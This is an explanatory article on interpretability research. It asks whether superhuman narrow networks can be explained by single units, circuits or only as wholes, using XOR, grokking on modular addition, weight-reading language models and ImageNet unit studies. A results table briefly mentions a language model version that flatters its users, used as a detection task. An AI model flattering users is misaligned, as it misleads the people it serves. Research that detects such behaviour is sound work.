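# Whether superhuman narrow neural networks can be explained by their parts or only as wholes

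## Neurons, features and what it means to explain a network as a whole

An artificial neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers. People write the training procedure, which sets the numbers using examples or games that the program plays against itself. Since the mid-2010s, such networks have overtaken the best human experts at a range of single tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess far better than any grandmaster, and the company's AlphaFold predicts the folded shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Other networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, a task at which eye doctors do little better than chance.

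Nobody programmed these abilities in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the insides of networks, says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The explanation for these abilities might lie in single elements of the network, in combinations of elements, or only in the organisation of the whole.

### Units, weights and training

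The single element is the unit, or neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A unit with inputs x1 to xn therefore outputs

h = ReLU(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b)

and the value of h for a given input is the unit's activation. Without the nonlinear step, stacking units would achieve nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

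Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes the network as one nested function, f(x) = fn(…f2(f1(x))), in which every layer turns one list of numbers into another. The layers between the input and output layers are called hidden layers. The list of activations in a layer is its activation vector, so a layer of 500 units represents each input as a point in a 500-dimensional space. Researchers often look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, as directions in that space. These directions may or may not line up with single units.

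Training starts from random weights. The program computes an output for an example, compares it with the desired output and boils the mismatch down to one number, the error L. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the rate at which L would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights at once, each a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

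where η is the step size. Then it does this again, often millions of times. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described an efficient way to do this in networks with hidden layers. They found that hidden units came to represent important features of the task, and that the interactions of the units captured its regularities, as Rumelhart and colleagues put it in their abstract. At no point does anyone give a unit a job. A unit ends up doing whatever happened to lower the error, given what all the other units were doing at the time.

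### What counts as superhuman

A network is "superhuman at a narrow task" if it scores higher than the best available people at one well-defined job. It need not outperform people at any other job, and the scoring method depends on the task.

In games, players' skill can be compared by having them play each other. Chess uses Elo ratings, under which a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, or about 91% for a lead of 400. The best programs have been so far ahead of humans for so long that they mostly play one another, so the link between their ratings and human ratings is rather indirect.

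Protein structure prediction relies on blind tests. The organisers of a regular contest, CASP, hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures researchers have worked out in the laboratory but not yet published, then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. There is no human score for comparison. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites predicting protein structure from sequence as a problem that people cannot solve at all.

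In medicine, researchers usually show the same images to the network and to a panel of specialists and mark both against a reference. A biopsy can prove the specialists wrong. But if the reference is the specialists' own majority vote, the network can at best match it, and "superhuman" means only that the network agrees with the majority more often than a typical panel member does.

All of these scores are averages over the cases in the test, so a network can score very well and still fail badly on inputs the test doesn't include. Outperforming people can also be easy when the task is one that nobody practises. Sharkey and colleagues mention a language model 1% the size of GPT-3 that is better than humans at guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

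### One unit per thing, or patterns over many

The simplest guess about how a network stores what it has learned is that it keeps one unit for each thing. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, and granted that it is easy to understand and build. They were connectionists, who in the 1980s modelled thinking with networks of simple units. Neuroscientists already had a name for the idea, the grandmother cell, which for decades was mainly used to argue against it. Jerry Lettvin coined the term around 1969 in a course at MIT, where he told an invented story about a surgeon who cures a patient's obsession with his mother by removing the several thousand brain cells that respond only to her.

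The alternative is a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units stands for a thing and each unit takes part in many patterns. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* gives a definition by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, in which no one unit is devoted to coding a given word, object or person. Distributed representations are attractive partly because the same units can represent more things. Ten on/off units can stand for ten things if each has its own unit, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. The disadvantage is that someone who looks at one unit learns very little.

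Brains seem to lie somewhere in between. In 2005 researchers who recorded from epilepsy patients found neurons that fired for pictures of one celebrity, such as Jennifer Aniston or Halle Berry, and in Berry's case also for her written name. They took this as evidence that few cells respond to each person, which is a weaker claim than one cell per person. Artificial networks were a mixture from early on too. Barez and colleagues point to work by Hinton from 1986 in which a network learned distributed representations whose individual neurons nonetheless encoded interpretable features. (A network may even store more features than it has units, a hypothesis called superposition, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate them.)

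### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a network's input, such as whether a chess king is in check, from the activation vector that input produces. They train it on many inputs labelled for that property. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, class probe results as associations, which cannot by themselves support a claim about what a layer computes. A powerful probe may also learn to compute the property itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control run on random labels. If a probe does about as well on random labels, its results show little about the network.

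In ablation, researchers remove part of a network by setting its activation to zero, or to its average, and see what the output loses. A loss is evidence that the part was necessary for those inputs. The absence of a loss is weaker evidence that the part was unnecessary, because some networks have backups. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes components in language models that compensate when another component fails, and cites one measurement in which they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image network, notes that results also depend on the replacement value, the performance measure and the reference inputs, and that researchers often leave these choices unstated.

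Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one chosen activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation has a causal influence on which landmark's city the model names. The test leaves out everything the two sentences share, such as the language or the fact that the answer is a city. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a patch can also produce the expected output through components that are normally dormant, and so reveal a route that the network does not ordinarily use.

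### A network small enough to explain completely

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. According to *The XOR Problem*, a chapter from a university course, it is the simplest true-or-false function that a single-layer perceptron (an early network with no hidden layer) cannot compute, and this finding helped cause a slump in neural network research from roughly 1969 to 1986.

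To see why a single ReLU unit cannot compute exclusive-or, let z(x1, x2) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b be the sum inside the unit. The unit's output must be higher on (0,1) and (1,0) than on (0,0) and (1,1). ReLU never falls as z rises, so z must also be higher on the first two inputs, which would make z(0,1) + z(1,0) greater than z(0,0) + z(1,1). But these two sums are equal whatever the weights, because both come to w1 + w2 + 2b.

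One hidden layer is enough to get round this. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook, use exclusive-or as their first example. Two hidden units will do:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output | exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
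| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit h1 counts the ones in the input, and h2 computes AND. The output is h1 minus twice h2, which equals exclusive-or, though neither hidden unit computes that function. This explains the network completely. It also shows that whether a representation is "local" or "distributed" depends on which feature one is looking for, since this layer has a dedicated unit for "both inputs are on" but none for "exactly one input is on".

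A probe that applies a threshold to h1 alone cannot pick out exclusive-or, because exclusive-or is true only when h1 is 1, which lies between its other values, 0 and 2. A probe that checks whether h1 equals exactly 1 gets all four cases right. But a probe that powerful could do equally well on the raw inputs, before the network has computed anything.

Ablation ranks the two units differently depending on the replacement value. Setting h1 to zero gives a total squared error of 6 over the four inputs, and setting h2 to zero gives 4, so h1 looks more important. If each unit is instead set to its average (1 for h1, 0.25 for h2), the totals are 2 and 3, and h2 looks more important. Patching can copy activations from a run on (1,1), where the output is 0, into a run on (1,0), where it is 1. Patching h1 alone gives an output of 2, and patching h2 alone gives −1. The output becomes 0 only when both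 are patched.

A person chose these weights to be neat, but training doesn't select for neatness. Suppose the output weight on h2 were −1 instead of −2, so that the network computed OR. *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Schmidt-Thieme, uses the average squared error over the four inputs for training. Here that error is 0.25, all of it from (1,1). A person would correct the one wrong weight. If we keep the hidden layer fixed for simplicity, a gradient step of size 0.1 moves that weight only from −1 to −1.05. It also moves the weight on h1 twice as far, from 1 to 0.9, although that weight was already right. The error still falls, to about 0.15. Training could also end at a different solution. The network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) computes exclusive-or without counting the inputs, using one unit for each way of having a single input on. Both networks give the same answers to all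 four inputs, so those answers can't show which network produced them.

### Three readings of "emerges from the whole"

People like to say that an ability such as AlphaZero's emerges from the whole network. This can mean at least three different things.

The idea that a network can be explained only as a whole can be read to mean that no single unit has the network's ability. That is true of the exclusive-or network, but it is a very modest claim, because no single transistor in a pocket calculator can do long division either.

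A stronger reading is that the ability depends on how the parts are connected, which is also true of the small network. With the same two hidden units, h1 − 2·h2 gives exclusive-or, h1 − h2 gives OR, and h2 alone gives AND, so knowing what each unit responds to is not enough to tell which function the network computes. But connections can be studied too. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of units or features and the connections through which they carry out some computation. The explanation of exclusive-or above describes a circuit.

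The strongest reading is that no account shorter than running the network predicts what it will do. This is false for exclusive-or, but that case is almost too small to count, because with only four possible inputs a table is about as short as any explanation. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd, extends exclusive-or to more inputs and is a better counterexample. *Breaking Through*, another chapter of the same course, notes that a network with one hidden layer can compute parity for any number of inputs. With twenty inputs there are 1,048,576 cases, and checking whether the number of ones is odd predicts the network's output in all of them.

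Even on the strongest reading, the network contains nothing beyond its parts. Its weights, wiring and nonlinear function determine the output for every input, and a person could in principle calculate that output by hand. In that sense the file of weights is already a complete explanation of any network, but it is no use to a human reader when there are millions of weights. The dispute is over whether a much shorter explanation would be enough, and how accurate it would be. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By that standard, understanding comes in degrees. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether the remainder has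 a short description that nobody has found or has none.

One short account that predicts the network's behaviour refutes the strongest reading for that ability. Years of failing to find one make that reading more plausible but do not prove it, especially since, as Barez and colleagues note, a network may represent things people have no words for.

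## Small networks whose learned procedure is known

Researchers have analyzed a network trained on a form of addition more thoroughly than almost any other trained network, and the result provides a standard to compare superhuman networks with.

The task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. Counting past 112 returns to 0, so 100 + 20 = 7.

### Memorising first, generalising later

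The first result of this kind came about by accident when someone at OpenAI went on vacation and left a small network training on addition modulo 97, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*. The network had already memorised its training examples but was doing badly on new ones, which is when people normally stop training. With more training, it suddenly became accurate on the new ones too. The team called this "grokking", after a science-fiction writer's word for very deep understanding.

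Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reproduced the effect in a simpler network and worked out what it had learned. Their network is a small transformer, the type used in today's language models. It represents each of the two input numbers as a list of 128 learned values, called an embedding. An attention step combines the lists, a layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result, and a final set of weights scores each candidate answer from 0 to 112. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

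There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the test pairs stayed low at first and climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. The network couldn't have answered the test pairs correctly by memorizing the training answers, so it must have learned some rule.

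### Addition as rotation

The network adds numbers modulo 113 differently from a person, who would add them and subtract 113 if necessary. It places each number n on a circle at the angle w·n, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers sit in order around the circle like hours on a clock. With a higher k, each step from n to n + 1 moves k positions around the circle. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of the angle for both inputs, a and b.

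The attention step and the ReLU layer then combine these values, approximately, according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

This amounts to turning the circle by a and then by b. The final weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

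A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so this score is highest at the correct c.

A clock with seven hours is small enough to do by hand. Take 3 + 5, which is 1 modulo 7, and k = 1. One hour is 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4. The cosine and sine for 3 are −0.90 and 0.43, and for 5 they are −0.22 and −0.97. The identities give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

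sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

and these are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. Nothing had to subtract 7, because a full turn brings the point back to where it started. The scores for all seven candidates look like this, with a second frequency added:

| Candidate c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
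| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but some wrong answers score fairly close to it. The second frequency widens the gap, because the wrong answers that score high at k = 1 score low at k = 2.

The problem is much worse with 113 hours, because at any single frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1, so a tiny error would change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one scores about 2.6.

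### What the neurons contribute

Most of the 512 units each use a single frequency. For 433 of them, Nanda and colleagues could account for over 85% of the variation in activation with a short formula made of sines and cosines at one frequency and their products. For instance, 44 of these units use frequency 14, and their output weights consist almost entirely of a sine and a cosine at that frequency.

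A neuron here has a role that can be described, but that role isn't addition. The activation of a neuron tied to frequency 42 rises and falls in waves as a or b changes, and many pairs with different sums produce the same value. The output weights obtain cos(w(a+b)) from a weighted sum of the neurons at that frequency, and sin(w(a+b)) from a different weighted sum of the same neurons. A single frequency still leaves near ties, and the correct sum stands out clearly only once all five frequencies have contributed. Someone who recorded from a single neuron would see a wave and have little reason to think of addition.

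To test whether the network actually uses this procedure, the researchers intervened on its activations. If it does, only ten directions in the 512-dimensional activation space should matter, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers kept only those ten directions, the loss (the error that training minimises) fell by half. When they removed those ten and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

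They also replaced the activations of the 433 units with the values from their formulas. Accuracy didn't change and the loss rose by 3%. A stricter replacement, which kept only the parts of the formulas that represent cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), lowered the loss by 77%. Both changes in loss were tiny in absolute terms, since the loss was only 0.00000024 to begin with and the network was already giving the right answers. But most of the activity that the formulas miss seems to be noise that slightly hurts performance, so an account can leave variance unexplained without having missed a mechanism.

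The account is still incomplete. No single-frequency formula fits the other 79 units that well, and the researchers left them unchanged in the first replacement test.

### Gradual change beneath the sudden jump

Once the researchers knew the final procedure, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured the loss with only the five key frequencies left in the output to see how well the rotation procedure worked on its own. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed to see how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

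For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and the key frequencies did nothing useful. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation procedure steadily formed and the answers to the training pairs came to depend on it, but accuracy on the test pairs did not improve. Test accuracy jumped in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, when the memorised answers faded away.

The main cause of grokking seems to be weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little throughout training. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the rotation procedure does, so steady shrinking favours the rotation procedure. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. Barez and colleagues report that this picture of two competing circuits also led to correct predictions, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising.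 Quanta Magazine describes a University of Maryland experiment in which some of the training answers were wrong. The network first memorised the errors, but after grokking it gave the correct answers even to those examples.

In this network, only the test scores changed suddenly. People often call an ability emergent because it appears suddenly, but the suddenness here is no evidence against an explanation by parts. However, the measurements depend on knowing the finished procedure, so they can only describe training in retrospect. Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when the jump in test scores would come.

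### Different procedures for the same sums

A team at MIT that included Ziming Liu found that networks trained on this task can learn different procedures. Some of the team's networks used the rotation procedure, which it called the "clock", and others used one that it called the "pizza".

The pizza procedure also places the numbers on a circle. It then bisects the angle between a and b with a line and reads the answer from the line's position. On the seven-hour clock, the lines for 3 and 5 and for 2 and 6 both pass through 4. The line for 0 and 1 passes midway between them and, on the other side of the centre, also through 4. All three pairs share the same line and sum to 1 modulo 7, so the line is enough to identify the sum.

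In theory this is exactly as accurate as the clock. According to Quanta Magazine, about 40% of the procedures that the MIT team's networks learned were versions of the clock or the pizza. The team could not decipher the others.

The other networks may still have a short explanation that no one has found, as the pizza networks once did. But even for a task this simple, an explanation of one trained network does not automatically carry over to another that learned the same task and gets the same answers. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, objects in the same article that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with what networks do today.

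Researchers have also looked for learned procedures in networks that act over many steps. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about moving boxes through a maze onto marked spots. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) count both among the studies showing that networks contain learned algorithms that causally affect their output, but say these studies focus on how an algorithm works when it succeeds. Finding planning in an agent therefore doesn't show how much of its behaviour the planning explains. In a chess network, Sandmann and colleagues found correct solutions that later layers overrode.

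### A language model that reads and writes weights

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual effort for one tiny network. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three collaborators at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could do some of this kind of work from the raw weights, printed as text. They called it weight-space programming. Astra correctly named the game for all four game-playing networks whose weights it was shown. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the other headline results, most of which appear here:

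| Task for Astra | Weights in the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say which shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | 3 of 3 correct |
| Say which language a text model learned, from its middle layers | 7.2 million | 6 of 6 attempts correct |
| Say which of two versions of a language model flatters its users | 270 million | 0 of 4 correct from weights alone |
| Repair a simulated car's controller that stalls at a ramp | 171,664 | Success in all 1,024 test runs, after changing 3.5% of the weights |
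| Improve the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 0.8 billion | Test score up from 7.9% to 48.1%, after changing 0.016% of the weights |
| Write a network that plays the video game Breakout | 20,486 | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network |
| Write a network that plays Go | about 1.5 million | Beat a trained network of equal size, using 50 batches of practice games |

Astra is at least thousands of times larger than these networks, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks the ability probably arose only because Astra had trained on earlier human experiments of the same sort. Kundu points out that most of the tests had one to four attempts, with no stated grading rules and no controls.

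Reading bears most directly on whether someone can explain a trained network, and the objections to the reading results are serious. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the work at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra again named every game, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was using the weights. But the first layer's weights record where each kind of object appears on the board, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap. On three new games that the researchers designed, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the mechanics, such as which action does what.

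A different model made a similar mistake with images. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the roughly 125,000 weights of a network that sorts photographs into ten well-known classes, four vehicles and six animals. He had secretly changed the order of the outputs. Claude correctly worked out which four outputs belonged together but called them animals, because those positions are animals in the usual order. Shown a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it labeled the output for trees "frog". These were mostly single runs and didn't involve Astra, but they show how a reader can find real structure in the weights and supply its meaning from memory.

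The language model's improvement is easier to explain by an end to its looping than by new mathematical skill. Qwen tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and Astra traced the looping to one direction in activation space that two of Qwen's layers write to. Weakening that direction let the model finish its answers. When the MIT team tried the same edit on a model that rarely looped, the score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report. Kundu had Claude repair Qwen instead, and Claude raised the score to as much as 58.1% by changing the output stage and leaving the looping direction alone. Since two different edits fixed the same fault, a successful repair is weak evidence that whoever made it understood the cause. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found in *WeightBench*, a set of 42 such tasks, that the Claude models did no better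 than guessing at telling impossible edits from difficult ones.

Astra's results held up best for writing network weights. Its new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in the Turing Institute's three runs. The trained network that scored 25 was probably a weak baseline, since other researchers have reported scores near 680 with better-tuned training. Still, Astra wrote working weights in a single reply, without running anything.

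The original Breakout network is also easy to explain. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle to that column. The network ignores the bricks. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude separately to turn the weights back into ordinary program code, and both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

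This is close to the old idea of one unit per thing, and it shows that a network can play a game well that way. It is much weaker evidence about trained networks. In a network trained on the same game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and they are typically small. The Turing Institute team also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious short program. Astra built a first layer of detectors for strokes, bars and loops and a second layer that matched them to hand-drawn patterns. Its networks averaged 49.6% correct, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average picture of each digit and 96.7% for a trained network of the same size.

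## What single neurons do in image classifiers, and what happens when they are removed

Sorting photographs by what they show is another task with no obvious short program, and trained networks passed the measured human score on it in 2015. The standard test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from cowboy boots to individual dog breeds. A network trains on about 1.2 million of these photographs and then labels new ones. In the version of the test that people also took, networks and people got five guesses per photograph and made an error only if none matched the official label.

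### The human score on ImageNet

The human score comes mostly from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which reports on a yearly contest using these photographs, describes how two annotators took the test. The main annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more at roughly one a minute, using an on-screen list of all 1,000 classes with 13 example photographs each. This annotator got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, got 6.8% wrong on the same images. The other annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 wrong, in nearly half of those cases because they overlooked the right class on the list. On 204 images that both people labelled, the human error fell to 2.4% when an answer counted as right if either of them had it.

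A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error of 4.94%. That beats the main annotator by 0.16 percentage points, well within the sampling error of about 0.6 points for a score based on 1,500 images. The researchers warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. They also pointed out that people lose marks on this test because they struggle to tell apart 120 kinds of dog and forget that some classes exist.

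The labels are a problem too. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use for testing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One image labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder. If the 2015 test images had labels about as bad, a network with a 5% error must have matched a wrong label on at least 7% of them, and so must the human annotator. The test would then have partly rewarded guessing the labellers' mistakes.

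Later comparisons between people and machines gave mixed results. People score about the same on ImageNet's test images and on ImageNetV2, a replication with new photographs, according to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Networks do noticeably worse on the replication, but *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) traces a substantial part of that drop to photographs with several valid labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that nearly half of the mistakes good networks still made were valid alternative answers, while about 40% were errors that a person spots easily. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that networks may also get part of their accuracy from quirks of ImageNet that people don't notice. The networks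 of 2015 were therefore superhuman at labelling ImageNet photographs, but by a small margin and compared with one well-practised person.

### Curve detectors

GoogLeNet became one of the most closely studied neural networks under its other name, InceptionV1. It was less accurate than the main human annotator, so its performance is near-human rather than superhuman. Like most image classifiers of its time, it is a convolutional network, in which each unit applies one small grid of weights at every position of the image. Each unit therefore produces a map of activations, one per position, and deleting the unit removes the entire map.

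In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that many of these units have a function that a person can name. Their main example is a family of ten units in an early layer. All ten respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different angle.

They gave seven arguments that these units detect curves, four of which concern what makes a unit fire. When the researchers adjusted an image step by step to excite a unit as much as possible, they got a picture of a curve. The ImageNet photographs that excited the unit most contained curves at the expected angle. The unit responded to drawn curves at that angle, but only weakly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they slowly rotated a photograph, one unit stopped firing as the next one in the family started.

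The other three arguments come from the weights. InceptionV1 has simpler curve detectors one layer earlier, and a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each of them to each later curve detector. When an earlier and a later detector respond to similar angles, the positive weights in their grid form a curve. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along that line, and earlier detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it. As expected, units in the next layer use the later detectors' outputs to detect circles and spirals.

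For the last and most demanding argument, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* shows that the hand-made units respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, over a range of angles and radii, although the trained units handle colour and texture better. About 50,000 weights are involved, but the explanation is far shorter because the ten units are nearly the same unit at ten rotations.

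This is very good evidence about what the units do, but it has gaps. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without looking at the activations of the unit under study. Strong activations almost always went with curves, but weak activations are much more common, and clear or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's total output. (The team suspects that many of the remaining patches contain faint curves that the person missed.) Olah and colleagues also mention many small weights whose role they don't understand, and units that respond to several unrelated things, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that are not single units. None of the seven arguments includes a measurement of how much worse the network would classify photographs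 without its curve detectors.

### Matching units to names

Studying ten units this closely took months. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated a cruder version of the job. They collected images in which people had marked which areas show a lamp, a leg, wood, the colour red and so on, for nearly 1,200 concepts. For each unit they marked the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then scored every pairing of unit and concept by overlap:

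overlap score = area in both ÷ area in either

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

That threshold looks very low, and critics have said so. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that even in the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units pass it, and about three-quarters of the concepts match no unit. But the highest possible score is low for rare concepts. If a unit's marked areas make up 0.5% of all image area and airplanes make up 0.05%, a perfect airplane detector scores only 0.1.

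Human raters were more generous, agreeing with a written description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise places. For 71% of those 194 units, or a little over half the layer, raters also agreed with the automatic label.

To test whether people would find a theme in anything, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, by rotating the axes of the activation space. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. A random direction is therefore much less likely than a single unit to match a concept. The rotation loses no information, so if the next layer first undoes it, the network gives exactly the same answers as before, even though its units match far fewer concepts.

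### Removing the units that matter to one class

A match with a concept doesn't prove that the network uses the unit. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on VGG-16, a larger network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts. The network was trained without object labels, but one unit had become an airplane detector. With a simple threshold, it distinguished airplanes from other things in ImageNet photographs with 85.6% accuracy, although its overlap score was only 0.09.

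The researchers then set units to zero and measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from the rest. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal reduced performance the most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
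| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty of this layer's 512 units account for nearly all of its contribution to recognising ski resorts, and the network hardly needs them for anything else. The pattern held across all 365 scenes. Removing a scene's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0% for that scene, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the units on training images and measured the damage on other images, so the result isn't an artefact of picking units that happened to matter in the test.

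Similar interventions worked in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 "tree" units deleted more than half of the tree area but left the buildings intact, and the network filled in the walls behind the trees. Switching on "door" units added a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky. The units have an effect that a person can name, but whether it occurs depends on the rest of the network.

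### Removing units regardless of class

Two years before the ski-resort experiment, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had reached a very different conclusion in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They studied a network that read handwritten digits, a larger one that sorted small images into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and a still larger 50-layer ImageNet classifier.

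They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class. If m1 is its average activation for its favourite class and m2 its average for all the others,

selectivity = (m1 − m2) ÷ (m1 + m2)

A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that fires only for cats scores 1. The researchers then set each unit to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose.

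Deleting the selective units, which are the easiest to understand, did not do the most damage. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so deleting the less selective units tended to do more harm. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Selective units were not more important in the ImageNet network either. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) reports that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons that respond to a confusing mix of things.

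The same team also deleted units in growing groups, in random order, from normal networks and from networks trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". Shuffled labels follow no rule, so a network can only memorise them. The memorising networks lost their accuracy after fewer deletions than the normal ones.

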